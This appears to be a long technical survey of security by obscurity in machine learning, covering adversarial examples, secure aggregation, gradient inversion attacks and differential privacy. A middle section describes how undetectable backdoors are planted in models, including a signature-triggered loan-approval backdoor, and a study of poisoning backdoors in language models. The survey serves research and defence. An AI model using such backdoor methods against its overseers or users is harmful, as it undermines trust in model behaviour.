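In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not need to be secret, so that an enemy could capture it without doing any harm. Claude Shannon later put this as "The enemy knows the system being used". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace how this became the consensus in computer security. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but object to relying on secrecy as the main protection. A system with a flaw is vulnerable even if nobody has found an attack that uses it.

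Cryptographers try to keep only a short key secret. Carlini and colleagues give two tests for a secret in a defence against adversarial examples.

- The defender can easily replace it if it leaks.
- An attacker who queries the system can't extract any information about it.

The phone's random number passes both. The phone draws a new one for every message, and the message reveals nothing about it. (The private word itself could never pass the first test, since nobody can replace what a person typed. But the word is the thing the phone is protecting, and Kerckhoffs's principle concerns the means of protection.)

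Hidden model weights fail both tests. Replacing them means training another model, which would probably share many of the old one's adversarial examples, since these often transfer between models. An attacker can also extract a good deal by querying the model and training a surrogate on its answers. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, lists gradient masking among the "security by obscurity" defences.

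In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) propose a defence that uses a secret key. They assume that the attacker knows the classification and defence algorithms but not the key. They report good results against well-known attacks in black-box tests and in grey-box tests, where the attacker knows part of the system. The key is easier to replace than a whole model. But the defended classifier still has to answer queries, and the key can't correct its errors, so an attacker can search for misclassified inputs by querying it.

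### Does a higher cost count as security?

All practical encryption protects data by making attacks take a lot of work, so making an attack harder is a legitimate defence. Its strength depends on how much harder the attack becomes. Guessing a 128-bit key takes up to about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, while Square Attack makes at most 5,000 queries per image in AutoAttack.

*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) describes Kerckhoffs's principle as a demand that a system withstand "unhindered probing", but the operator of a prediction service can make those queries harder to send. With a limit of 100 queries a day, 5,000 queries take 50 days. The operator can also watch for accounts that submit thousands of nearly identical pictures. These measures help against an attacker who has to query. But an attacker with 50 accounts needs only one day, and one with a good enough surrogate sends only one query,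 the finished adversarial example.

Limits don't apply to an attacker with their own copy of the model. Queyrut and colleagues point out, however, that in federated learning the attacker has limited time before the server sends out a new model. The time limit helps less if adversarial examples made for the old model still work on the new one, and many probably do, since one round of training usually changes the weights only a little.

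How long an attacker keeps trying also depends on the payoff. An attacker who wants one spam email to get through may give up after a hundred queries. An attacker designing a sticker that makes every car with the same software misread a road sign has more reason to continue, because they have to design it only once and can use it many times. The defender also has to close every route, since the attacker needs only one that works.

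Delaying an attack protects a model better than it protects private data. A service that replaces its model every month may be adequately protected if an attack takes three months. A leaked medical record is still sensitive years later, and a server that stored a client's gradient in 2020 can try a 2026 attack method on it. Making gradient inversion difficult is therefore weak protection, whereas a message that is independent of the data stays safe against any future attack.

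In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) model the attacker and the defender as circuits and compare their sizes. The attacker may submit any input that the defender can't tell from a natural one. They prove that for every classification task a small enough circuit can learn, there is either an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, or a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S, or both. If S is a trillion, the weaker side's circuit has a size well under a million.

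The attack in this theorem works without seeing the defender's model, so where the attack exists, hiding the weights doesn't help an outmatched defender. The theorem doesn't tell us which of the two exists for a task such as recognising photographs. It also doesn't extend to tasks with many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues construct such a task for which neither exists, under cryptographic assumptions and with a smaller gap in resources.

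### Adversarial examples that exist but can't be found

A stronger objection is that finding an adversarial example might be infeasible, as breaking a good cipher is. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that this can happen, by building a learning task that uses digital signatures. In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret signing key can produce a short code for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but nobody without the signing key can feasibly forge one.

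One construction starts with any classifier that has adversarial examples and changes the task so that every input comes with a signature and the public key for checking it. The new classifier labels the input as before if the signature is valid and reports tampering if it isn't. An attacker who alters the input needs a signature for the altered version, and can't feasibly make one. The attacker could try to substitute their own public key, but the task stores the key in an error-correcting code with enough redundancy that small changes don't affect the key the classifier reads.

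The adversarial examples still exist. An attacker with unlimited computing power could alter the input as before and then try every possible signature until one worked. A 256-bit signature could take up to about 10⁷⁷ attempts. A realistic attacker can barely raise the classifier's error rate above its ordinary level, while an unlimited one can do at least as much damage as against the original classifier.

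The fourth step of the argument about input gradients therefore isn't true of every model. But the protection here comes from keeping a signing key secret, not from hiding a gradient. Unlike hidden weights, the key passes the tests for this kind of secret. It is the only secret and isn't in the classifier, so publishing all the classifier's weights wouldn't help anyone forge a signature.

A classifier for road signs can't refuse to answer, so Garg and colleagues built a second task in which the classifier always gives a label. Realistic attackers almost never fool it, while unlimited ones reduce its accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing between its two labels. They also proved a converse, that wherever realistic attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, some underlying computational problem must be hard to solve in typical cases.

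This is hard to use in practice because someone trustworthy has to sign each input before an attacker can touch it. A camera could sign its photographs, but if an attacker has put a sticker on a road sign, the camera will sign a photograph that includes the sticker. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness could protect ordinary image classification, but they cite a case where it can't. When the entries of the input are statistically independent, an attacker who may change only a limited number of them can find adversarial examples efficiently.

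Computational hardness can also work against the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) shows that for some tasks a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, but no efficient algorithm in a broad class can find it.

### Weaknesses that only a key-holder can use

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use digital signatures to create adversarial examples. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company adds a signature check to the network. If part of an application is a valid signature of the rest, the check overrides the classifier's decision and approves the loan. The company can then charge applicants for advice on which digits to change.

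Nobody without the signing key can feasibly find an application on which this classifier and the honest one differ, even with all the weights. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help them find a new one. Even if the honest classifier had no adversarial examples, every input to this one has an adversarial example that only the company can find. An inspector who read the weights might notice the signature check, since this construction doesn't disguise it.

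A second construction hides the backdoor from inspectors too. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and stay fixed. The company draws these weights from a special distribution. No efficient test can distinguish this distribution from the usual one unless certain lattice problems, of the kind that underlie modern cryptography, are easy to solve. To use the backdoor, the company adds the key to the input, so anyone who sees the input with and without the key can easily subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor themselves.

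Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that someone without the key to that second construction can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable and still give its owner no advantage.

Their own construction does give an advantage for a different kind of adversarial example, a collision, which is a pair of distinct inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. The first layer again has fixed random weights and outputs fewer numbers than it takes in, the later layers roughly preserve distances, and the inputs are whole numbers. Mapping many inputs into a smaller space makes collisions inevitable, but finding them requires solving a hard problem over whole numbers.

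A first layer with the single row (1, √2) shows why it matters if the attacker can only add whole numbers. Adding (√2, −1) to any input leaves the output unchanged, and ordinary algebra finds this solution immediately. If the attacker can only add −1, 0 or 1 to each entry, the smallest change in output they can get by altering the input is about 0.41, from adding (1, −1). With 100 inputs, there are too many combinations to try, and rounding the algebraic solution gives poor results.

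The trainer avoids the search by choosing the change first and then drawing random weights that nearly cancel it. In a test with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted change moved the first layer's output by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three search algorithms without the key found a change that moved it by 0.03. The algorithms had every weight and could have computed any gradient. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that collisions of this kind exist in honestly trained networks of the same design, where nobody has a key.

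These results depend on design choices that few deployed models share. Bogdanov and colleagues trained their demonstration model to summarise pictures of clothing instead of classifying them, because a classifier's small final layer would probably have broken the distance requirement.

It also matters how the backdoor gets into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. Training on those examples produces a model that recognises the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant.

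Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. With a key designed to be cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. An attacker who wants a weakness that only they can use must plant it another way, such as through the random numbers used to start training or the weights themselves.

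## Ways of hiding parameter gradients and what each leaves visible

A server that trains a shared model needs only the total of its clients' gradients, because it combines them into one step. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server this total and hides the individual gradients.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients, Ana, Ben and Cara, have the values 3, 5 and 1. Each value stands for one entry of that client's gradient, and the clients follow the same steps for every entry.

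1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. Ana and Ben get 10, Ana and Cara get 4, and Ben and Cara get 7. They can do this by passing messages through the server, which can't work out the masks from what it passes on.
2. Within each pair, one client adds the mask to their value and the other subtracts it.
3. The server adds up the three messages. Every mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel.

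| Client | Value | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | + 10 + 4 | 17 |
| Ben | 5 | − 10 + 7 | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | − 4 − 7 | −10 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The messages don't show who had which value. If Ana and Ben each had 4 and their shared mask was 9, all three clients would still have sent the same numbers. For any three values that add up to 9, some set of masks would produce these messages.

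For the server to learn nothing more, every mask has to be equally likely. It's impossible to choose with equal probability from all whole numbers, so real protocols use a fixed range that wraps around, as the phone did with its four words. If the range is 0 to 99, Cara's −10 becomes 90, and the total of 109 becomes 9.

Phones often lose their connection, and then some masks don't cancel. If Cara disappears before sending, the server has 17 + 2 = 19, which is Ana's and Ben's 8 plus the leftover masks 4 and 7. The clients therefore give each other pieces of their secrets at the start, so that enough of the remaining clients can together reveal Cara's masks. But if Cara's message was only delayed, the server could use those masks to uncover her value when it arrives, since −10 + 4 + 7 = 1. To prevent this, each client adds another mask that it shares with nobody. For any one client, the others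 help to reveal either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes what the two most influential versions guarantee, those of Bonawitz and colleagues (2017) and Bell and colleagues (2020). Both have proofs that the server learns only the total, even if it breaks the rules and some clients help it. In the 2017 version, those clients must make up less than a third of the group. With Ana's and Cara's help, the server could compute Ben's value as 2 + 10 − 7 = 5. The clients also need a reliable way to check each other's identities, because otherwise the server could invent Ana and Cara. The server gets no total unless enough clients finish, which sets a minimum group size.

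### Adding encrypted gradients

Homomorphic encryption lets someone do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The clients encrypt their values, the server combines the encrypted numbers, and the result decrypts to the total. Some schemes put each value in an exponent, so multiplying the encrypted numbers adds the values, just as 2³ × 2⁵ × 2¹ = 2⁹. Real schemes use very large numbers and mix randomness into each encryption, so nobody without the key can recover the exponent.

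In one common arrangement, the clients all hold the same decryption key and the server doesn't have it. The server sees neither the individual gradients nor their total, so it learns less than it would under secure aggregation. But if any client gives the server the key, the server can decrypt every client's gradients. Other schemes split the key so that several clients must cooperate to decrypt anything.

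The main drawback of encryption is the extra computation and communication. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) note in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* that these can dominate training. Paillier encryption, a widely used scheme, turns each number into 4,096 bits at a standard key length. A gradient entry normally takes 32 bits, so the traffic grows 128-fold unless the clients pack several entries into each encrypted number. Masked values, by contrast, are hardly longer than the originals.

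Neither method changes the total, apart from some rounding, so the model trains about as well as it would without them.

### What the total gives away

The total alone can reveal a lot. If Ana, Ben and Cara could only have had values from 0 to 5, a total of 15 would mean that each had 5. In the four-word language model, a row of zeros for "dreadful" in the summed gradient would show that no client had typed it.

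The sum of the clients' gradients is, apart from a scaling factor, the gradient one client would compute on all their data at once. Attacks on batches therefore still work, but on a larger batch. The cascade recovered nearly all of a batch of 128 ImageNet photographs, so secure aggregation would hardly protect two clients with 64 photographs each. With four such clients, the server would recover about a sixth of the photographs. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested gradients from single clients, but the algebra doesn't depend on who owns the examples.

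The server would not know whose photographs it had recovered. This protection, which Pasquini and colleagues call "privacy by shuffling", is weaker when the data identifies its owner, as a picture of a face or a signed letter does. Totals can also reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, which is why, according to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, developers typically combine secure aggregation with differential privacy.

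Members of a small group can also learn about each other from the total. If the total is 9, Ana can subtract her own value and find that Ben and Cara have 6 between them. In a group of two, she would know the other value exactly. Secure aggregation would therefore not have protected the two Swedish health-care providers from each other.

Repeated rounds give the server more equations. Suppose the values stay the same, but a different pair takes part each time. The totals are 8 for Ana and Ben, 6 for Ben and Cara, and 4 for Ana and Cara. These totals add up to 18, which counts each client twice, so the three values sum to 9. Cara's value is then 9 − 8 = 1, Ana's is 3 and Ben's is 5.

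According to Pasquini and colleagues, an attack by Lam and colleagues does this on a large scale under three conditions. The server must send the same model in every round, because a different model would produce different gradients. The clients must train on the same data each time, and the server needs some information about who took part. These conditions rarely hold for phones, which mostly join only once. In projects between hospitals or banks, however, the groups are small and the same members come back every round, so they are exposed to both weaknesses.

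### A server that sends different models

The proofs for secure aggregation assume that the server has no control over the clients' values. In federated learning, each client computes its value from a model that the server sent, so the server can influence it. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can use this influence to recover one client's gradient from the total.

To get Ana's gradient, the server sends her the real model and sends Ben and Cara a broken one. In the example network, the server could set all the hidden weights to 0 and the hidden biases to −1. Every hidden neuron then receives −1 for any input and ReLU outputs 0, so the gradient for the hidden weights is zero. Ben's and Cara's values are now both 0 instead of 5 and 1. They send 0 − 10 + 7 = −3 and 0 − 4 − 7 = −11, and Ana sends 17 as before. The total is 3, which is Ana's value.

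The masks have worked as designed, and a perfect protocol would give the same result. A larger group doesn't help either, because clients that contribute zero don't hide anything. The trick fails only for the biases of the network's last layer, which make up 1,000 of about 25.6 million parameters in ResNet-50. Pasquini and colleagues ignored these biases and still reconstructed images from the recovered gradient, using the search by Geiping and colleagues.

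The attack also works with federated averaging. A client with the broken model gets zero gradients at every step and returns the weights unchanged. The server knows those weights, so it subtracts one copy for each such client from the sum, which leaves Ana's trained model.

A subtler version targets a tiny part of the gradient, such as two entries out of millions. The server alters Ana's model so that these entries are nonzero only if her data has a chosen property, such as including a particular record. It alters everyone else's model so that these entries are always zero. The server then learns whether Ana's data has the property, and the attack is hard to notice because the rest of the training continues almost as usual.

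Clients can block both attacks by checking that they all received the same model, which *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends. One way is to mix a short fingerprint of the model into the random numbers that generate the masks. Masks then cancel only between clients with the same model. In the example, Ana's masks with Ben and Cara would stay in the total, so the server would get a meaningless number.

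This check doesn't stop a server that sends every client the same altered model, such as one with biases that make the neurons fire rarely. The cascade almost completely recovered a batch of 300 photographs this way, and those photographs could have come from ten clients with 30 each. To catch this, the clients would have to inspect the weights themselves.

### Altering the gradient without a proof

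Other defences change the gradient before the client sends it, to leave too little information for a reconstruction. Several began as ways to save network traffic. Quantising rounds each entry to one of a few levels, pruning (also called sparsifying) drops most entries, and sign compression sends only each entry's sign.

The example network shows why these measures can fail. Its two hidden neurons have weight gradients (−0.5, −1) and (1, 2) and bias gradients −0.5 and 1. If the client drops the third of these six entries that is smallest in magnitude, it removes the two values of −0.5. The second neuron's gradients remain, and dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient gives the private input (1, 2) exactly.

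Sign compression hides the input better here, because the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 6) give the same six signs. But larger networks send more signs. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 270,000 parameters, so its signs take up eleven times as many bits as an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image.

Yue and colleagues tested such measures with a better search. Their clients trained on batches of 16 ImageNet photographs for five local epochs (passes over the data), and the server was honest but curious. The attack adjusts a version of the photograph a quarter as wide and high, which has 3,072 colour values instead of 49,152. At each step it enlarges this version, computes the gradient it would produce and compares that with the observed one. The search takes about 100 steps instead of the usual 10,000 or more, and a neural network trained on public photographs then sharpens the result.

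Sign compression has no useful derivative, so Yue and colleagues compared the observed signs with a smooth S-shaped function of the gradient of the attacker's guess. Athalye and colleagues had already attacked image defences by replacing steps that lack useful derivatives with smooth functions.

The attack recovered recognisable pictures whether the client rounded every gradient entry to three bits, dropped 95% of the entries, or sent only their signs. It also worked against two more elaborate defences, Soteria and PRECODE. Soteria alters the gradient of one fully connected layer. The attack reconstructed the slightly distorted picture that matched the altered gradient, then cleaned it up. PRECODE adds a block with random behaviour to the network. The server knows the block's weights, so the attack included the block in its search.

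Both defences resisted the older searches, according to their designers. But in Yue and colleagues' setting, the search by Geiping and colleagues failed even when the client sent an unaltered gradient, so having no defence would have looked just as safe against it.

The evidence is limited because the sharpening network was trained on ImageNet photographs and the private pictures also came from ImageNet. An attacker whose public pictures look less like the private ones would probably do worse.

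### Training a network to undo the defence

In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) replaced the search with a trained network. Their attacker collects data that resembles the clients' data, computes the gradient for each example with the current model, and applies the client's defence to it. The attacker then trains the network to predict each example from its defended gradient. To adapt to a new defence, the attacker only has to apply that defence to the training gradients. For images, training took about an hour and a half on one graphics card.

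The table gives the average squared error of the reconstructions on CIFAR-10 for a small network called LeNet. For comparison, guessing the same average colour for every picture would give an error of about 0.06.

| What the server receives | Geiping's search | Search with an image generator | Trained network | Trained network, four clients added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
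| Signs only | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Largest 1% of entries | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.031 |

The search with an image generator was the best attack on the full gradient. When the client sent only signs, both searches did worse than a flat-colour image, but the trained network still recovered the main content of the pictures. The signs therefore still contained information that the older searches had failed to use.

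LeNet has about 15,000 parameters, so the largest 1% is only about 150 numbers and their positions. The error there is much higher, at 0.029, but still half that of a flat colour. Adding up the gradients of four clients also helps less than one might hope. But on ResNet-20, the error for four clients was between 0.035 and 0.039 with or without a defence, so those pictures must have been very rough.

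The attacker doesn't need much data. A network trained on only 500 images still beat both searches on defended gradients. When trained on pictures of entirely different kinds of object, it did badly until Wu and colleagues added synthetic images with similar statistics, which brought the error for sign compression down to 0.036.

Sign compression did not stop the attack on text either. When clients trained the language model BERT to judge whether sentences were grammatical, the trained attack network recovered 62% of the words from full gradients and 64% from signs. TAG, an older attack that searches for the input, recovered 8% from full gradients and 2% from signs.

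On a small model trained to predict the next word, the TAG attack recovered 74% of words from the full gradient and 100% from its signs alone. A server with the full gradient can always discard everything but the signs, so the defence can't have revealed anything new. Wu and colleagues conclude that comparing signs suited the attack's search better than the comparison its designers had chosen for full gradients. A low score on a defended gradient may therefore only mean that the attack is poorly suited to the defence.

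### Two defences from 2026

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, propose GHOST, a defence that changes the text instead of the gradient. It replaces every token with one that has a similar embedding but a different meaning. It rules out candidates that share a dictionary form with the original token, are mutual nearest neighbours with it, or have too many neighbours in common with it. From the rest, it picks those that keep the model's internal values closest to those for the original sentence. The client trains on the substitute text, so even a perfect gradient inversion recovers that text and not the original.

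In one example, the sentence "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" becomes "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions." Some meaning survives, since "ends" becomes "concluded" and "stalled" becomes "discouraged".

Feng and colleagues ran existing attacks and measured the word overlap between the recovered and original text on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest attack, DAGER, scored 0.96 on emails used to train Llama-2-7b, an openly published language model. It still scored 0.96 when the client randomly dropped 99% of the gradient. With GHOST, the score fell to 0.02.

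They then tested five attacks designed for GHOST. The attacker has the full substitute text, knows the algorithm and its settings, and can list the tokens that each substitute might have replaced. Four of the attacks pick a likely original for each token separately, such as the one with the most similar embedding. The fifth trains a language model to turn substitute text back into ordinary text, using documents from a similar field. Knowing the defence helped. The best of these attacks scored 0.29, recovering nearly three words in ten, while the standard attacks scored at most 0.08.

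These tests are much more thorough than those behind most earlier defences, but they aren't conclusive. An attacker could also run a guessed sentence through GHOST and check whether it produces the observed substitutes, which none of the five attacks does. The defence also reduced BERT's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews from 92% to 82%. Across the nine classifiers on that task, accuracy fell by 2 to 25 percentage points.

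*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) compares several defences for images under the same five attacks. The scores measure how similar the reconstructed pictures are to the originals, where 1 means identical. On CIFAR-10, when 90% of the gradient was dropped, three classic search attacks scored 0.04 or less, but CI-Net, which generates the picture with a large neural network, scored 0.85. On chest X-rays protected by the Soteria defence, the classic searches scored below 0.04 and CI-Net scored 0.96. The networks used sigmoid activations, which make inversion easier, so these scores probably overstate the risk for ordinary models.

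Ren and Zhang's defence, NODE, adds random noise at right angles to the gradient. In the strongest version, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient, but it doesn't cancel the step that training needs. CI-Net's score fell to 0.08, while the model's accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 89.3%.

All five attacks are older than NODE, so none of them is adapted to it. An adapted attack might work when the private data is easy to guess. The message keeps a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, whereas in a network with 11 million parameters, like the one in the experiments, random noise would typically have a cosine of only about 0.0003 with any given direction. An attacker with a list of possible inputs could therefore compute the gradient of each and look for one whose cosine with the message is unusually high. This could confirm that a suspected photograph was in the private data, though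 it wouldn't recover an unknown photograph.

Ren and Zhang also found a mistake in a 2025 defence that was meant to send a gradient at right angles to the true one. The published version kept some of the true direction, and when they corrected this, training sometimes no longer worked.

### How far the parallel with adversarial examples goes

Yue and colleagues' title echoes *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In both lines of work, defences looked safe until somebody designed an attack specifically for them.

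Someone attacking an image classifier can repair a broken input gradient, because the weights contain everything needed to compute it. But a server can't restore the entries that a client has dropped from a parameter gradient, because it would need the private data to recompute them. It can only guess them from what such data usually looks like. Discarding information can therefore protect the data if the client discards enough. It is hard to know how much is enough, because the information that training needs often also allows a rough reconstruction of the data.

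Clients can also use secure aggregation, whose proof covers every feasible way of analysing the masked messages, including attacks researchers haven't tried. Masking can't help a defender against adversarial examples, because the attacker there isn't trying to learn a secret.

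## Noise on gradients and noise on inputs

Secure aggregation hides each client's gradient but leaves the total and the trained model exposed. Differential privacy uses random noise to limit how much either can reveal about one person.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Imagine running the same training procedure M twice, on datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record. The procedure is differentially private if no outcome is much more likely in one run than in the other. For every set of outcomes S,

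P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^B · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + s

B is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The slack s is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit, at most about one divided by the number of records. (Papers write ε and δ for B and s, but those letters have other meanings here.)

Differential privacy limits the factor by which a message can shift the server's estimates about the private data, whereas a message independent of that data wouldn't shift them at all. Suppose the server estimates that a user is twice as likely to have typed "awful" as "bad". If s is zero, seeing the result can raise that ratio to at most 2e^B, which is 2.2 for a budget B of 0.1, 5.4 for a budget of 1 and about 44,000 for a budget of 10. The limit holds whatever information the server has about everyone else. No later calculation on the result can break it, so a better attack network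 of the kind that undid sign compression can't either.

### Private training step by step

The standard method is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each training step works as follows.

1. Pick a random batch, including each example with a fixed probability q.
2. Compute each example's parameter gradient separately.
3. Clip each gradient g by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), which shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C.
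4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

In the example network, the hidden layer's gradient for the input (1, 2) has entries −0.5, −1, 1, 2, −0.5 and 1, and length 2.74. With C = 1, clipping divides every entry by 2.74, so the second neuron's weight gradient becomes (0.37, 0.73) and its bias gradient 0.37. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient still gives (1, 2), so clipping alone doesn't hide the input. Clipping caps each example's influence so that a known amount of noise can hide it. If σ = 1 and the noise on these three entries happens to be 0.9, −1.2 and 0.4, the same division gives about (1.65, −0.61).

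Training still works because the noise added to the summed gradient stays the same size however many examples are in the batch. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model trained this way, with batches of about 518,000 text sequences and σ = 0.61, so the noise on each entry of the average gradient was about a millionth of C.

In federated learning, it matters who adds the noise. If the server adds it, the server receives the exact gradients first, so the noise protects only against outsiders. If each client adds all the noise the total needs, the total becomes very noisy. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, so each client can add less. The standard deviation of independent noise from 100 clients is only ten times that of one client's noise, so each can add a tenth of that amount.

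Every noisy gradient uses up some of the budget. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the approximate cost of T steps:

B ≈ q √(T log(1/s)) / σ

Training for four times as many steps uses twice the privacy budget. In practice, software calculates the privacy loss more precisely, and developers choose the amount of noise and the number of steps to stay within a budget set in advance.

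The calculation has to match what the software does. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, point out that the usual analysis covers the noisy sum but ignores the division in the last step. The divisor can differ slightly depending on whether a person's record is present, which changes the scale of the noise. In a model with many parameters, an observer can detect that change. In one setting, the usual analysis implied that an attacker who detects half of the records present would raise false alarms more than 40% of the time, but the corrected figure was below 20%. Wang and colleagues also tested four implementations on small datasets, and all four leaked more than the usual analysis allows.

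### What is proved about reconstruction

Hayes and colleagues assume a very strong attacker, who knows every training record except one and sees every noisy gradient. They build on a bound that Balle, Cherubin and Hayes proved in 2022, which is simplest when s = 0. If training had left out the unknown record, the result would contain no information about it, and the attacker would guess it with probability at most κ, the success rate of the best guess made in advance. Including the record can multiply the probability of any set of results by at most e^B, so the attacker's success rate is at most κe^B.

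Suppose the record is a photograph of a car, and the attacker wants the four digits on its number plate. The best advance guess succeeds one time in 10,000. With a budget of 4, the attacker succeeds at most 0.55% of the time. With a budget of 10, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

DP-SGD has a nonzero s, so Hayes and colleagues computed a tighter bound directly from the noise. They used 100 training steps, a privacy budget of 4 and a list of ten candidates for the missing record, from which a blind guess succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker can succeed at most about 20% of the time if each step uses 1% of the data, and about 35% if each step uses nearly all of it. Their attack computes each candidate's clipped gradient and picks the candidate that best agrees with the noisy gradients across all the steps. It succeeded 15% and 32% of the time in these two settings. The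 same privacy budget can therefore allow quite different reconstruction risks, depending on how much of the data each step uses.

Reconstructing a record without a list of candidates is much harder. When Hayes and colleagues adapted gradient matching to noisy gradients, it began to work well only at privacy budgets between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

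Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, explain why larger records need larger budgets. They measure the budget on a different scale, here called c, on which about 1.05 corresponds to a budget of 8 with s = 10⁻⁵. They prove a lower limit on the attacker's error for any private procedure and any attack. If the record is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, the limit simplifies to

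(attacker's average squared error) / (error from always guessing the average) ≥ e^(−2c/d)

For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and c = 307, the attacker's error is at least 82% of the error from guessing the average. With c = d, this lower bound falls to 14%.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also show that an attack can succeed once c is far above d. Their example is linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, with noise added once to the finished weights. At the exact best weights, the gradients of all the records and of a penalty on large weights add up to zero. An attacker who knows all the other records can compute every term except the missing record's parameter gradient, and so can work out that gradient, which is a multiple of the record itself. Because of the noise, the result is approximate, with a relative error of roughly d/c. The attack also worked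 on photographs of elephants and pandas, but they proved its success only for linear regression.

The pixel values in real images depend on one another. If the records lie in an s′-dimensional space that the attacker knows, the threshold falls from d to s′. Short secrets need much smaller budgets still. A choice between four words contains about 1.4 nats of information, the unit in which c is measured, so c = 307 would do nothing to protect it.

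*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) points out a further weakness of the bounds built on κ, which depend on the attacker's single most likely guess. An attack could reconstruct a rare record without exceeding the bound. If 30% of messages say "ok", for example, κ is at least 0.3, so the bound permits a high success rate even if the attacker is recovering unusual messages.

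Better bounds on privacy risk let developers use less noise. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez et al., 2025) derives a bound that allows about 20% less noise at the same estimated risk. In one text classification task, this raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. The paper also applies the bound to the state-level data of the 2020 US census, published with a privacy budget of 10.6. Under a standard analysis, that release could improve an attacker's chance of guessing a personal attribute by more than 99 percentage points. The new bound limits the improvement to 52 points in the worst case, and to less than 0.001 points for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

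### The cost in accuracy

| Model and test | Budget | Private accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, only the last layer trained privately | 1 | 61.88% | 93.91% |
| CIFAR-10, only the last layer trained privately | 10 | 89.09% | 93.91% |
| CIFAR-10, only the last layer trained privately | 100 | 91.27% | 93.91% |
| CIFAR-10, whole network trained privately | 1 | 56.4% | over 95% |
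| VaultGemma, TriviaQA general-knowledge questions | 2 | 11.24% | 39.75% |

The first three rows come from Hayes and colleagues, who started with a network already trained on ImageNet photographs. The noise doesn't protect those photographs. The fourth comes from *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026). VaultGemma is compared with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size. The VaultGemma team describe their model as roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier, and they detected no memorised training text in it. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, so it is weaker for someone whose writing fills many sequences.

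Part of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable under the usual definition of differential privacy. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) prove that, for one pass over the data with M updates, a worst-case attacker gains a substantial advantage over guessing if σ is below 1/√(2 ln M). With 10,000 updates, the threshold is σ = 0.23. Below it, such an attacker can tell whether a particular record was in the data with an average error rate of at most 27%, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute the limit to the definition's assumption that the attacker sees every update, so it may not apply to an attacker who sees less.

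### Why the same noise doesn't hide an input gradient

Suppose one entry of a gradient is 0.1 and the noise has standard deviation 1. Someone who sees the noisy entry once would get its sign right only 54% of the time. If they averaged 10,000 copies, each with fresh noise, the noise in the average would have standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, a tenth of the entry's value.

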